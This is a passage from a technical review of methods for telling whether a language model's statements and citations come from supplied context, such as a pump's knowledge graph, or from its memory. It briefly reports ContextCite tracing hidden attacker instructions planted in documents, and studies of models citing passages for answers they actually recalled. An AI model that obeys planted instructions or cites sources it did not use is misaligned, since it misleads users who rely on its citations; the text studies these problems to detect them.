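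The choice of words followed a fixed rule: the four consecutive words of the sentence with the most characters. To score a rerun, the researchers found the new sentence that best matched the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage. They then subtracted the rate at which the model cited that passage with nothing planted in it:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The result is the attributable rate, the part of the raw rate that the planted words caused. For passages the first answer had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the software always chose the most probable token, the model would repeat its original answer. The researchers also tried replacing an uncited passage with one from a different question. This replacement changes the prompt even before any words are planted, so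 the control needed new runs. All the models they tested together cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 control records.

The table shows the researchers' main measure, the attributable rate for uncited passages. They tested the base model and three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
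|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training did not make citations detectably more faithful. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the result to the rewards, none of which depended on whether a sentence cited the passage it was based on. But they gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them run their own searches, as they had learned to do, so the training might still affect citations in normal use.

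The control made the most difference for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. The base model's raw rates for these passages were between 79% and 90%, but they are not good evidence of post-rationalisation because they were inflated by how the researchers chose the passages. The count included a citation anywhere in the new answer, and the researchers had selected the passages because the model already cited them. The control rate was therefore 100%, and the attributable rates were between −10 and −21 points. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, the attributable rates were between 11% and 20%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

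This casts doubt on the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. It does not explain why their 57% for uncited passages is so much higher than 14%, since the control subtracts nothing for those passages. The studies used different models, prompts and planted phrases, and they counted differently. Khan and Bhuyan kept reruns in which the phrase did not reappear, because the same words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted.

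These rates don't measure how often answers came from memory. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, because a model answering from memory could still cite the Ledger passage as the best match. The probe shows that a few words can easily move a citation, which is a reason to distrust citations in general, but it doesn't identify the source of any particular step.

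Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing an altered passage might be following instructions, since the planted words are now in the passage and the model was told to answer only from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. The problem would be bigger in a graph, where a triple is only a few words long. Adding "drain the casing before" to a triple about the pump's motor would come close to writing a new fact, and a model could reasonably cite it.

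### Labelling sentences by source

A more ambitious check would label the origin of every sentence, including those that should have no citation. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, had professional annotators do this for 1,200 answers from four models. They object that an entailment check looks only at the cited passages and can penalise sentences that need no citation, such as a restatement of the question. Their annotators saw the question, all the retrieved passages and the whole answer, and gave each sentence one of four labels:

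| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Repeats or rephrases the question | 0.6% |
| Retrieval | The retrieved passages support it fully or partly | 87.0% |
| Response | Follows only from earlier sentences in the answer | 9.3% |
| Model | Comes only from the model's own knowledge | 3.1% |

The 3.1% figure is weak evidence of how much the models relied on memory. The instructions define the model's own knowledge as whatever annotators cannot find in, or reasonably infer from, the question, the passages or the rest of the answer. The label therefore records a lack of support, and a remembered sentence that the passages happen to support counts as "retrieval".

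In the pump plan, an annotator would label the draining step "retrieval" even if the model had remembered it. The annotator would label both air bleeding and the self-test "model", although air bleeding is sound practice and the self-test is made up. "Refit the cover, then bleed the air from the casing" would be labeled "retrieval" because the graph supports the first half, and the label wouldn't show that the model added the second. Xu and colleagues handle such cases at a later stage, where annotators can add a citation numbered 0 for the unsupported part and lower the rating.

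The annotators' agreement on the labels was 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement. This shows that people can consistently compare an answer with its sources, but they would agree just as well on a sentence the model remembered if the passages also supported it. The automated version, which uses GPT-4o to assign the labels, has the same limitation. It also made mistakes, often by confusing the "model" and "retrieval" labels.

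A judge who sees only text can still learn something about origin. If neither the request nor the graph contains or implies a step, the graph cannot have supplied its content, though the model may have misread a triple. The "model" label is therefore fairly good evidence that the content came from the model's weights. The "retrieval" label is weaker evidence for the graph, to a degree that depends on the step. A model is unlikely to guess an unusual part number that appears in the graph, so a match probably means that it used the graph. A match on "drain the casing" is much weaker evidence, because the model could easily have written that step anyway. To weigh a match, the judge needs some idea of what the model would have written without the graph, which the finished plan does not show.

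### When support is enough

Many readers don't need to know where a step came from. A technician about to tighten the bolts wants to know whether the manufacturer specifies 40 newton metres. A citation to a triple that gives this value for this pump is enough, even if the model remembered the number. A support check also catches many of the errors that matter most in a repair, such as a torque that differs from the cited triple or a self-test that no triple mentions.

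A remembered step can be better supported than a copied one in one respect. If the model copied the torque value from the graph, comparing it with the graph confirms only that the copy is accurate. If the model remembered the value from a separate manual, its agreement with the graph is some further evidence that the value is right. That evidence is weaker if the manual and the graph both took the value from the same document.

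Other tasks need both kinds of attribution. Worledge and colleagues give the example of legal drafting, where sources must confirm that a document follows local law, but it also matters which training documents the model borrowed from. For the pump, the source of a step matters when the manufacturer revises its graph. If a new version of the pump drains itself and the manufacturer deletes the draining triple, a model that remembers the draining step may keep writing it. Support checks on the old plan could not have revealed this risk, because the step would have passed whether the model had copied it from the graph or remembered it.

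## Removing parts of the graph and reading the model's internal state

A support check passes the draining step whether or not the graph helped to produce it. A more direct test is to delete the draining triple from the prompt and see whether the step becomes less likely. This approach, called context attribution, scores each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and look for signs of memory in the numbers the model computes as it writes.

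### Leaving out one triple at a time

The simplest removal method is leave-one-out. It keeps the finished plan fixed and measures how much less likely that plan becomes when one triple is missing. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used earlier reads:

score of cᵢ = log P(Y | C, X) − log P(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

C is the supplied graph, cᵢ is one of its triples, X is the request and Y is the plan. For this calculation, the software feeds the existing plan to the model instead of having it write a new one, and records the probability the model gives each token in the plan. To score a single step, the software counts only that step's tokens and keeps the earlier steps in the input.

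Suppose the model gives the torque step a probability of 0.90 with the full graph and 0.01 without the torque triple. With natural logarithms, the triple's score is log 0.90 − log 0.01, or 4.5. If the draining step has a probability of 0.95 with its triple and 0.94 without it, that triple's score is 0.01.

The method needs one run with the full graph and one more for each triple, so a graph of 100 triples takes 101 runs. Liu and colleagues describe several shortcuts. The software can reuse its calculations for the text before the deletion, which saves about half the work, or delete whole groups first and then test only the members of the groups that mattered. A smaller model from the same family can also score the large model's answer. In question-answering tests on models of about 70 billion parameters, combinations of these shortcuts ran up to 300 times faster than the full method and still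 found most of the sources that the full method ranked highest.

Two of the shortcuts are risky for tracing provenance. Deleting groups of triples works well when the members' scores add up to the group's score, which fails if two triples state the same fact. Scoring with a smaller model is risky because it usually remembers less. It may rely on the draining triple where the large model does not, and would then give that triple a high score that is wrong for the model that wrote the plan.

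### Fitting a score from random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sources at once. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the supplied material into d sources. The researchers mostly used sentences, but triples would work too.
2. Draw a random mask v, a list of d ones and zeros in which each source has an even chance of staying (1) or going (0).
3. Remove the sources marked 0 and compute f(v), the probability that the model gives to its original answer.
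4. Convert that probability to log-odds, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which suits a linear fit badly, while log-odds have no limits.
5. Repeat for many masks and fit g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes the weights of unhelpful sources to zero. LASSO suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it keeps the number of masks low. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a 98-sentence text. On summarisation and question answering with two small open models, using 32 masks matched or outperformed leave-one-out and methods based on the model's attention or gradients. The researchers judged each method by how well its scores predicted the effect of deleting sources.

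ContextCite is very good at finding content that only the prompt could have supplied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on documents in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to the model. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B. A pump's unusual torque value is a similar case, because the model could get it only from the prompt.

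However, the method can miss indirect influence. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the method may find no source for the age, because the birth year remains in the answer's preceding sentence when the software deletes it from the documents. Plans contain many such links. Deleting the torque triple would barely affect a closing step to confirm that the bolts are at 40 newton metres, because the number already appears a few steps earlier.

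### Removing nodes, edges and sub-paths

Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, delete parts of a graph directly. Their graph, which a language model built from medical articles, has about 53,000 entities and 133,000 edges. For each question, the system finds the entities mentioned, takes the shortest path between them in the graph, and turns that path into text. It then deletes one node (an entity), edge (the relation between two entities) or sub-path (typically a whole triple) from the path and asks the question again. It records only whether the answer changes, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities.

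Balanos and colleagues give the example of an exam question about a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid. The student must classify the condition as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path links the lung condition to the lack of fluid through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension. With the full path, the system answers "an association". The answer changes to "a sequence" when they delete either the hypertension node or only the relation between hypertension and the fluid. When they delete the entire second triple, the system still answers "an association".

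The system identifies hypertension as the most important condition for the answer. But "a sequence" is the correct classification, so the full path seems to have led the model to a wrong answer, even though it may have learned the correct one in training. A closed-book run would have helped to check this, but the method doesn't include one. Oddly, deleting the whole triple had less effect than deleting only the relation inside it. Deleting the relation leaves a damaged line of text in the prompt, and that alone may have changed the answer.

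On one set of medical questions, sub-paths accounted for 57 of 128 cases, nodes for 41 and edges for 30. On another set, sub-paths accounted for 23 of 37. Working on the path takes about 20 model calls per question, compared with more than 60 for a method that deletes five tokens of text at a time.

Removing different parts of the graph tests different things about a repair plan. Deleting the "precedes" link between draining and unbolting tests whether the model can order those steps without the graph, while deleting the "drain casing" node tests whether it would still include draining in the plan at all.

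### When a fact is in several places

All these methods have trouble when the model can get a fact from more than one place. Suppose the pump's graph contains two facts, each stated in two triples. Draining appears in (drain casing, precedes, unbolt cover) and in (seal replacement, includes, drain casing). The torque appears in one triple about the bolts and another about the cover. The model learned in training that pumps need draining, but its training data did not include this pump's torque. The invented probabilities below show how likely the model is to write each step.

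| Triples left in the prompt | Draining step | Torque step |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Either one alone | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Leave-one-out compares the first two rows. Every triple scores log 0.97 − log 0.96, or about 0.01, so all four look irrelevant even though the torque step depends entirely on the graph. Deleting both triples at once separates the two steps, giving scores of 0.07 for the draining step and 3.9 for the torque step.

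ContextCite does better here because a quarter of its random masks remove both triples. If all four combinations come up equally often and LASSO's shrinkage is ignored, each torque triple gets a weight of about 3.7 and each draining triple about 0.6. A single torque triple with no duplicate would have scored 7.4, so each copy gets half the weight. The linear fit is also poor. When one triple remains, it predicts a probability of about 0.82 for the torque step, but the true probability is 0.96. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this failure when many sources contain the same information, and suggest holding back a few masks to check the fit. With five copies of a triple, only one mask in 32 would remove them all.

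In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in long documents such as financial reports, where a chart's figures often reappear in the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and hid the passage or chart that annotators had marked as the source. When the fact had a copy elsewhere in the input, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When the researchers hid every known copy, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. So for 41% to 56% of the answers, hiding only the marked source would have made it seem unnecessary, although the answer depended on the fact it contained. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the pattern was the same in all four models.

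The researchers also ran ContextCite on one of the models. A marked source with copies received about a third of the score of one without copies, but the source and its copies together received about as much as a single source normally would. This matches the splitting in the pump example.

The remedy is to delete every statement of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic search for copies, and hiding what it found had 78% of the effect of hiding all the annotated copies. The search should be easier in a graph because its triples share entity names, but some copies are indirect. A graph may store both (cover, has part, bolts) and (bolts, part of, cover), or store a torque for a class of pumps that includes the one in question.

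Deleting all the triples that support the draining step still leaves the copy of that knowledge in the model's weights. If the plan still includes the step, an auditor can add a closed-book run, in which the model gets no graph at all. If the model still writes the step, its memory is enough to produce it, and the triples' low scores don't mean that they are irrelevant. If the step disappears only when the whole graph is removed, something else in the graph must be prompting it. Neither result shows which source the model used when it had both, because nobody can remove its memory of draining pumps for a single run.

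### Planting knowledge in the weights

In a July 2026 paper, Trinh and colleagues tested how memory affects these scores by training models on a known collection of cybersecurity documents. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models then answered multiple-choice questions without being given any passages. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so the training had clearly added knowledge.

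They then gave the models the mixed passages described earlier, three from the training documents and three from held-out documents. GPT-4o had chosen the passages for relevance and joined them into one smooth text. The researchers compared four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the passages into halves and keeps the most influential groups. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the passages.

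To see whether each method picked out useful passages, Trinh and colleagues took the k passages with the highest scores and measured accuracy with and without them, using the model from before the extra training:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / gain

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / gain

The gain is accuracy with all the passages minus accuracy with none. Suppose a model gets 50% right with no passages, 70% with all six, 60% with only the top one and 65% with the other five. The top passage has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a necessity of 0.25. The researchers combine the two by taking the square root of their product, which gives 0.35 here.

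To measure ranking stability, they compared the order of the passages before and after the extra training. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, looks at the share of passages that two rankings have in common at each depth:

agreement = (1 − ρ) × (A₁ + ρA₂ + ρ²A₃ + …)

A_d is the share of the top d passages that the two rankings have in common. With ρ = 0.5, agreement on first place carries half the weight, agreement on the top two a quarter, and so on. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B, two of the three models tested. Its sufficiency and necessity figures are for the single top passage.

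| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 3 8B | Necessity, Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Llama 3 8B | Sufficiency, Qwen3 32B | Necessity, Qwen3 32B | Agreement, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

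On the larger model, the top passage alone recovered more than half of the gain, but removing it reduced the gain only slightly. The other passages evidently contained much of the same information, as with the duplicate triples. TracLLM usually identified the most useful passages, though its rankings were among the least stable.

Across all three models, ranking agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.31 on this measure, so the lowest results are close to chance. The rankings of the same passages for the same questions therefore changed considerably once the model had learned some of the passages. Part of the change may come from the extra training rather than the planted facts, and testing a model trained on unrelated documents would help to show this. However, the three methods that rely on output probabilities gave lower scores overall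 after the training, which points to the planted facts, since scores should fall if the model relied less on the passages.

The last test measured whether the scores could identify which passages came from the training documents. The methods don't label passages this way, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert the scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as new to the model if it had more than an equal share of the total score, and as already learned if it had less. For the other two methods, the rule also took into account how well the model answered without any passages. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered incorrectly before the training and correctly right after it, both times without passages. Guessing would label half the passages correctly, and the best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B.

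The crude conversion rules can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC of about 0.5 mentioned earlier doesn't depend on any cut-off. The labels are a more serious difficulty, since they record whether a passage was in the extra training, not whether the model used it to answer. A model that had learned the answer might ignore all six passages, and then even a perfect measure of their influence couldn't sort them by origin. The result therefore shows that an auditor can't infer a passage's origin from its score, but it doesn't show that the scores measure influence incorrectly.

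Fine-tuning is also an imperfect stand-in for pretraining, the original training on a vast body of text. A routine step such as draining a pump may appear in thousands of pretraining documents, in many different wordings. Trinh and colleagues instead trained the model for three passes over a small, specialised collection, shortly before the test, and changed only the added weights. Facts learned that way may be easier or harder to displace with a passage. The held-out documents are also public, so the original model may already have been trained on some of them. The researchers recommend repeating the tests with other training methods and settings.

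### Reading the source from hidden states

The other approach looks for a trace of the source inside the model. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

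p(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If such a simple formula can separate answers recalled from memory and answers taken from the prompt, then the hidden state contains information about each answer's source in an accessible form.

The hard part is finding examples with reliable labels. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built the AttriWiki dataset from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They picked names from each passage and tested whether the model could supply them unaided, with three prompts: an invented dialogue, a direct question and the passage cut off just before the name. They counted a name as known if the model succeeded on any of the three.

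They then made only one source available. For a known name, they deleted every mention of it from the passage and asked the model to complete a sentence describing the person or thing, so that a correct answer had to come from memory. For an unknown name, they left it in the passage and deleted a different name, which kept the two kinds of passage similar. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

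Their main probe combines the hidden states of all layers, with learned weights for each layer. It reads them at the first token of the answer, before the model has written the name. The first row of the table gives the probe's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the two sources. The other rows give the share of answers with the stated label.

| Test | What could supply the answer | Result |
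|---|---|---|
| New AttriWiki pages | Memory or passage, never both | F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| SQuAD, questions with a passage | Passage | 92% to nearly 100% labelled passage |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Memory | 96% to nearly 100% labelled memory |
| Known fact, irrelevant passage | Memory | 92% labelled memory |
| Known fact, unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer's words | Memory | 72% labelled correctly |
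| Known fact, passage that states it | Either | 87% labelled passage |

The SQuAD and WebQuestions sets each contain only one kind of answer, so a probe that only detected whether the prompt included a passage would also score well on both. The test with irrelevant passages rules this out, since the probe still labelled 92% of the answers as memory. The wording of the passages also reveals some of the labels. Classifiers given only the text reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.67 on AttriWiki, well below the probe but above guessing.

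The probe is less reliable when the answer's words appear in an unrelated passage. A more complex probe, which had done slightly better on AttriWiki, fell to 54% on this test, close to chance. Both probes seem to rely partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt, but the simpler one does so less.

The last row of the table is the closest to the draining step, because both the model's memory and the supplied text contain the answer. Brink and colleagues interpret the 87% as a preference for the passage. The result shows that the probe isn't just detecting whether the model knows a fact. But nobody knows which source these answers came from, so the 87% doesn't measure the probe's accuracy. A probe that responded to the answer's presence in the prompt would give much the same result, and none of the training examples had both sources available.

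The researchers also tested prompts that contradicted what the model remembered, so the answer showed whether the model followed the prompt or its memory. The probe's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81, higher than that of an earlier probe that other researchers had trained on such conflicts. F1 varied widely by subject. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.84 on geography and 0.37 on companies and their products, a subject that AttriWiki barely covers.

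### The wrong source and the wrong answer

Brink and colleagues then checked whether the model made more mistakes when it used the wrong source. They paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, so it needed its memory, and facts it didn't know with the right passages, so it needed the text. When the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage, the error rate was up to about 70% higher than when it had relied on memory. When the model relied on memory but needed the passage, the error rate was about 30% higher.

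These are relative increases, and they don't prove that using the wrong source caused the errors. A confusing question could make both the wrong source and a wrong answer more likely. Many answers were also wrong when the model used the right source. A plan would have the same problem if it copied an outdated torque value from the graph. A probe could still help an auditor decide which steps to check first.

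### Weighing probes against removal scores

The probes' success is consistent with the near-chance results of Trinh and colleagues because the two studies set different tasks. Brink and colleagues asked whether an answer came from memory or from the passage, mostly when only one of them could have supplied it. Trinh and colleagues asked which of several relevant passages the model had already learned. They also used methods that weren't trained to recognise sources, whereas a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples. Removal scores seem weak on the first, easier task as well, since Abbas and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67 for leave-one-out in a comparison of ten methods.

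Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) came closer to the task set by Trinh and colleagues in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, and used pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They compared a model's hidden states with and without a supplied document, and trained a classifier to tell whether the document had been in the model's pretraining data. Across nine open models, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while methods that used only the probability of the document's text reached about 0.6 at best. So the hidden states may contain information about familiar text that the output probabilities don't.

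The classifier might have recognised newer subject matter, because the familiar documents were Wikipedia articles from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones dated from after February 2018. Matching the topics more closely changed the AUROC by no more than 0.06 on three models, but performance collapsed on another benchmark, which the researchers attribute to confounding between subject areas. They also stress that the method can't certify which source the model used for a particular output. It can indicate that the model had probably been trained on text about draining pumps, but the draining step could still have come from the graph.

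None of these studies tested a probe on the steps of a plan. AttriWiki consists of names, with numbers and dates deliberately left out, so a value such as 40 newton metres is unlike any of the training examples. The step "Drain the casing" contains no name, and Brink and colleagues report that their method struggles when an answer has no clear name to locate. A manufacturer could build its own examples by testing which repair steps a model knows and then adding or removing the matching triples. This need not be expensive, since adding a model to AttriWiki cost $2.33 in fees for GPT-4o mini and took up to about ten hours on one graphics processor. But each model needs its own probe, and a new version usually needs a new one too.

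A probe also requires the hidden states, which in practice means having the model's weights. An auditor who can reach a model only through a company's online service generally can't read its hidden states. Leave-one-out and ContextCite need less access, but they need the probability of a fixed piece of text, which many services don't provide. The method of Balanos and colleagues works with any model that accepts a prompt. The auditor deletes the triples that state a step, requests the plan several times, and counts how often the step still appears.

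## Changing a supplied fact to see which source the model follows

Deleting the draining triple leaves the step's origin unclear, because the model can write the same words from memory. Replacing a fact with a false one is often more informative. Suppose an auditor changes the torque in the pump's graph from 40 to 46 newton metres and asks for a new plan. If the new plan uses 46, the model followed the graph, and if it uses 40, the model followed its memory of the original.

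Researchers call this method counterfactual substitution. It goes back to a 2021 study in which Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct names in passages with wrong ones and checked which name question-answering models reported. In November 2026, Abbas and colleagues used it to measure how often a model answers from memory while citing a retrieved passage.

### The procedure

Adapted to a graph, their protocol has six steps:

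1. Save the request, the supplied graph and the plan.
2. Pick a value v that appears in both the graph and the plan, but not in the request.
3. Choose a false value v′ of the same kind.
4. Replace v with v′ everywhere the graph states the fact.
5. Send the same request with the altered graph, in a new conversation and with the same settings.
6. Read the new plan. If it gives only v′, the model followed the graph. If it gives only v, the model followed its memory. If it gives both or neither, the case is undecided.

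Step 2 excludes values in the request because the model could copy them from there. Step 4 needs the most care, since a graph can hold the same torque in several places:

| Place in the pump's graph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | (cover bolts, tighten to, 40 newton metres) | (cover bolts, tighten to, 46 newton metres) |
| Node label | Cover bolts, 40 Nm | Cover bolts, 46 Nm |
| Description | "Tighten crosswise to 40 newton metres" | "Tighten crosswise to 46 newton metres" |
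| Converted value | 29.5 pound-feet | 33.9 pound-feet |

A search for "40" would miss the torque where it is given in pound-feet, and might wrongly change a flow rate of 40 litres a minute. If several bolts share one node for "40 newton metres", renaming that node changes the torque of all of them. Abbas and colleagues used software that replaced text rather than facts, and they found a few such errors. In one case, the software matched "1982" inside "1982-83".

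The altered graph also has to stay consistent. If another triple caps the torque at 45 newton metres, a value of 46 contradicts it, and the model may reject the edit for that reason alone. *MemoReason*, the benchmark that pairs real documents with fictitious versions, uses explicit rules for this, such as requiring that parts add up to their total and dates stay in order. Preparing its 100 documents took about 200 hours, though changing a single torque value is far less work.

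The new plan should use 46 for this pump, because the training data does not contain the pump's torque. If the plan still uses 40, the auditor should first look for a copy of the old figure that was left unedited. For a well-known pump, 40 would suggest that the figure came from memory. The model might also reject 46 and write 50, a figure remembered from a general table of bolt torques. That case would be undecided under the rule, even though the number came from memory.

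This may be common. *MemoReason* tested nine models on documents with fictitious names and numbers, and all nine reasoned less accurately than on the real versions. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions reproduced the original fact. Familiar content evidently helped the models in ways that searching their answers for the original fact would not reveal. But many questions involved arithmetic or several steps, so a wrong answer could match neither version for reasons unrelated to memory.

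Chance variation can also obscure the result. Abbas and colleagues always took the most probable token, so an unchanged prompt gave an unchanged answer. Many services instead sample from the probabilities, so an auditor using one needs several plans from each version of the graph. If 40 is missing from three of ten plans written from the original graph, its absence from one plan written from the altered graph is weak evidence that the alteration removed it. The altered plans contain a deliberate error, so they must never reach the technician.

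### How often answers came from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that take a few sentences to answer, and supplied five retrieved passages with each question. The prompt asked for citations in the ALCE format and included two worked examples. The software then looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it. Between 542 and 613 of each model's 800 answers had such a number.

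The table covers the decided cases. The last column gives the share of claims from memory that had at least one citation.

| Model | Decided cases | From memory | Rate | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 89% |
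| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they followed the text. The citations for remembered answers were necessarily wrong, because the edit had removed the remembered number from every passage. For example, the altered passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the 7B model wrote the correct year, 1037, and cited two of those passages.

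Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, probably because they have memorized more. Most of the evidence for this trend comes from the two smallest models, because the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models are within the margin of error. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama relied on memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

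The rate also depends on how far the false value is from the true one. The researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, by 18 to 40 (the default, used in the table above), or by 120 to 200.

| Model | 2 to 5 years | 18 to 40 years | 120 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |

A model that refuses to date a film to the 1850s is showing good judgement, and it may have used the passages for everything else. Abbas and colleagues therefore say they measure resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest change comes closest to showing where an answer came from. This is a reason to change the torque to 46 rather than 400, since a model, like an engineer, might reject 400 as implausible without remembering anything about this pump.

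The number of passages made no detectable difference, but the number of worked examples did. The 7B model's rate rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four.

These figures do not measure the share of a plan's steps that come from memory. The researchers discarded 19% to 24% of cases as undecided, and tested only numbers in answers to factual questions. They also tested the 7B model on other kinds of answers, and found rates of 4.5% for long explanations and 2.4% for lists. Those rates are based on four and three cases from memory, because few answers contained a number to replace.

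### The number left in the title

The first results were much higher because the software had edited the text of each passage but not its title. For example, the text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the protocol counted the answer as memory.

The researchers found the error by having people label a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. People and software disagreed on 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because the original value was still visible. Among the answers first attributed to memory, 31% to 95%, depending on the test, had the original value still visible in a title or in the question. The corrected protocol edits titles and excludes any value that appears in the question.

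| Model | Type of question | First protocol | Corrected protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual (ASQA) | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Factual (ASQA) | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lists | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Long explanations | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Factual (ASQA) | 12.4% | 6.5% |

The early rates were fairly similar across models and datasets, so the researchers at first thought the finding was stable. Node labels and descriptions in a graph serve the same role as titles. If the auditor changes only the torque triple and the description still gives 40, a plan that uses 40 may still have taken it from the graph.

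### Models that notice the change

The largest Qwen model often questioned the false value it was given, a response the protocol was not designed for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the false year from the passages, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In other answers it also stated the year it remembered. Abbas and colleagues counted 140 answers from this model that contained both values and an objection, about a quarter of its total. Llama produced five such answers, the 7B Qwen model one, and the smaller models none.

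The researchers count these answers as following the passages because each one reports the supplied value. If they were left out, the share of the 14B model's answers that came from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. The model still objected 43 times when the date was changed by only two to five years, so impossible dates don't explain all of the objections.

Such answers also explain most of the disagreement between the software and human judges in a second check. Three people labelled 120 of the 14B model's answers under the corrected protocol. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 82.8% of cases, slightly more often than pairs of judges agreed with each other (74.8% to 81.4%). Of the 20 mismatches, 18 were answers that the software attributed to the passages and the judges to memory. In 15 of those, the answer followed the passage but included an objection to it. The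 judges' reading is understandable, because an objection shows that the model's memory conflicts with the passage, but the model still reported the supplied number.

An objection in a pump plan would alert the technician to a conflict between the graph and the model's memory, but newer models do not reliably raise one. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models had repeatedly stated correctly. The models had to choose an answer and justify it in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was to adopt the false claim without comment.

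A model that mentioned the conflict was also much more likely to keep its own answer, whereas the 14B Qwen model still reported the supplied value in the 140 cases where it objected. The tasks differ, so size alone may not explain either pattern. Luo and colleagues also found that Gemini and two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the justification. An auditor who can save the reasoning text should search both it and the plan for objections.

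### The prompt affects the result

Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, far above the rates that Abbas and colleagues report. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such results differ because the prompts put the model in different situations. In the 2021 study, a replaced name often clashed with the rest of its passage, which made it easier for the model to reject.

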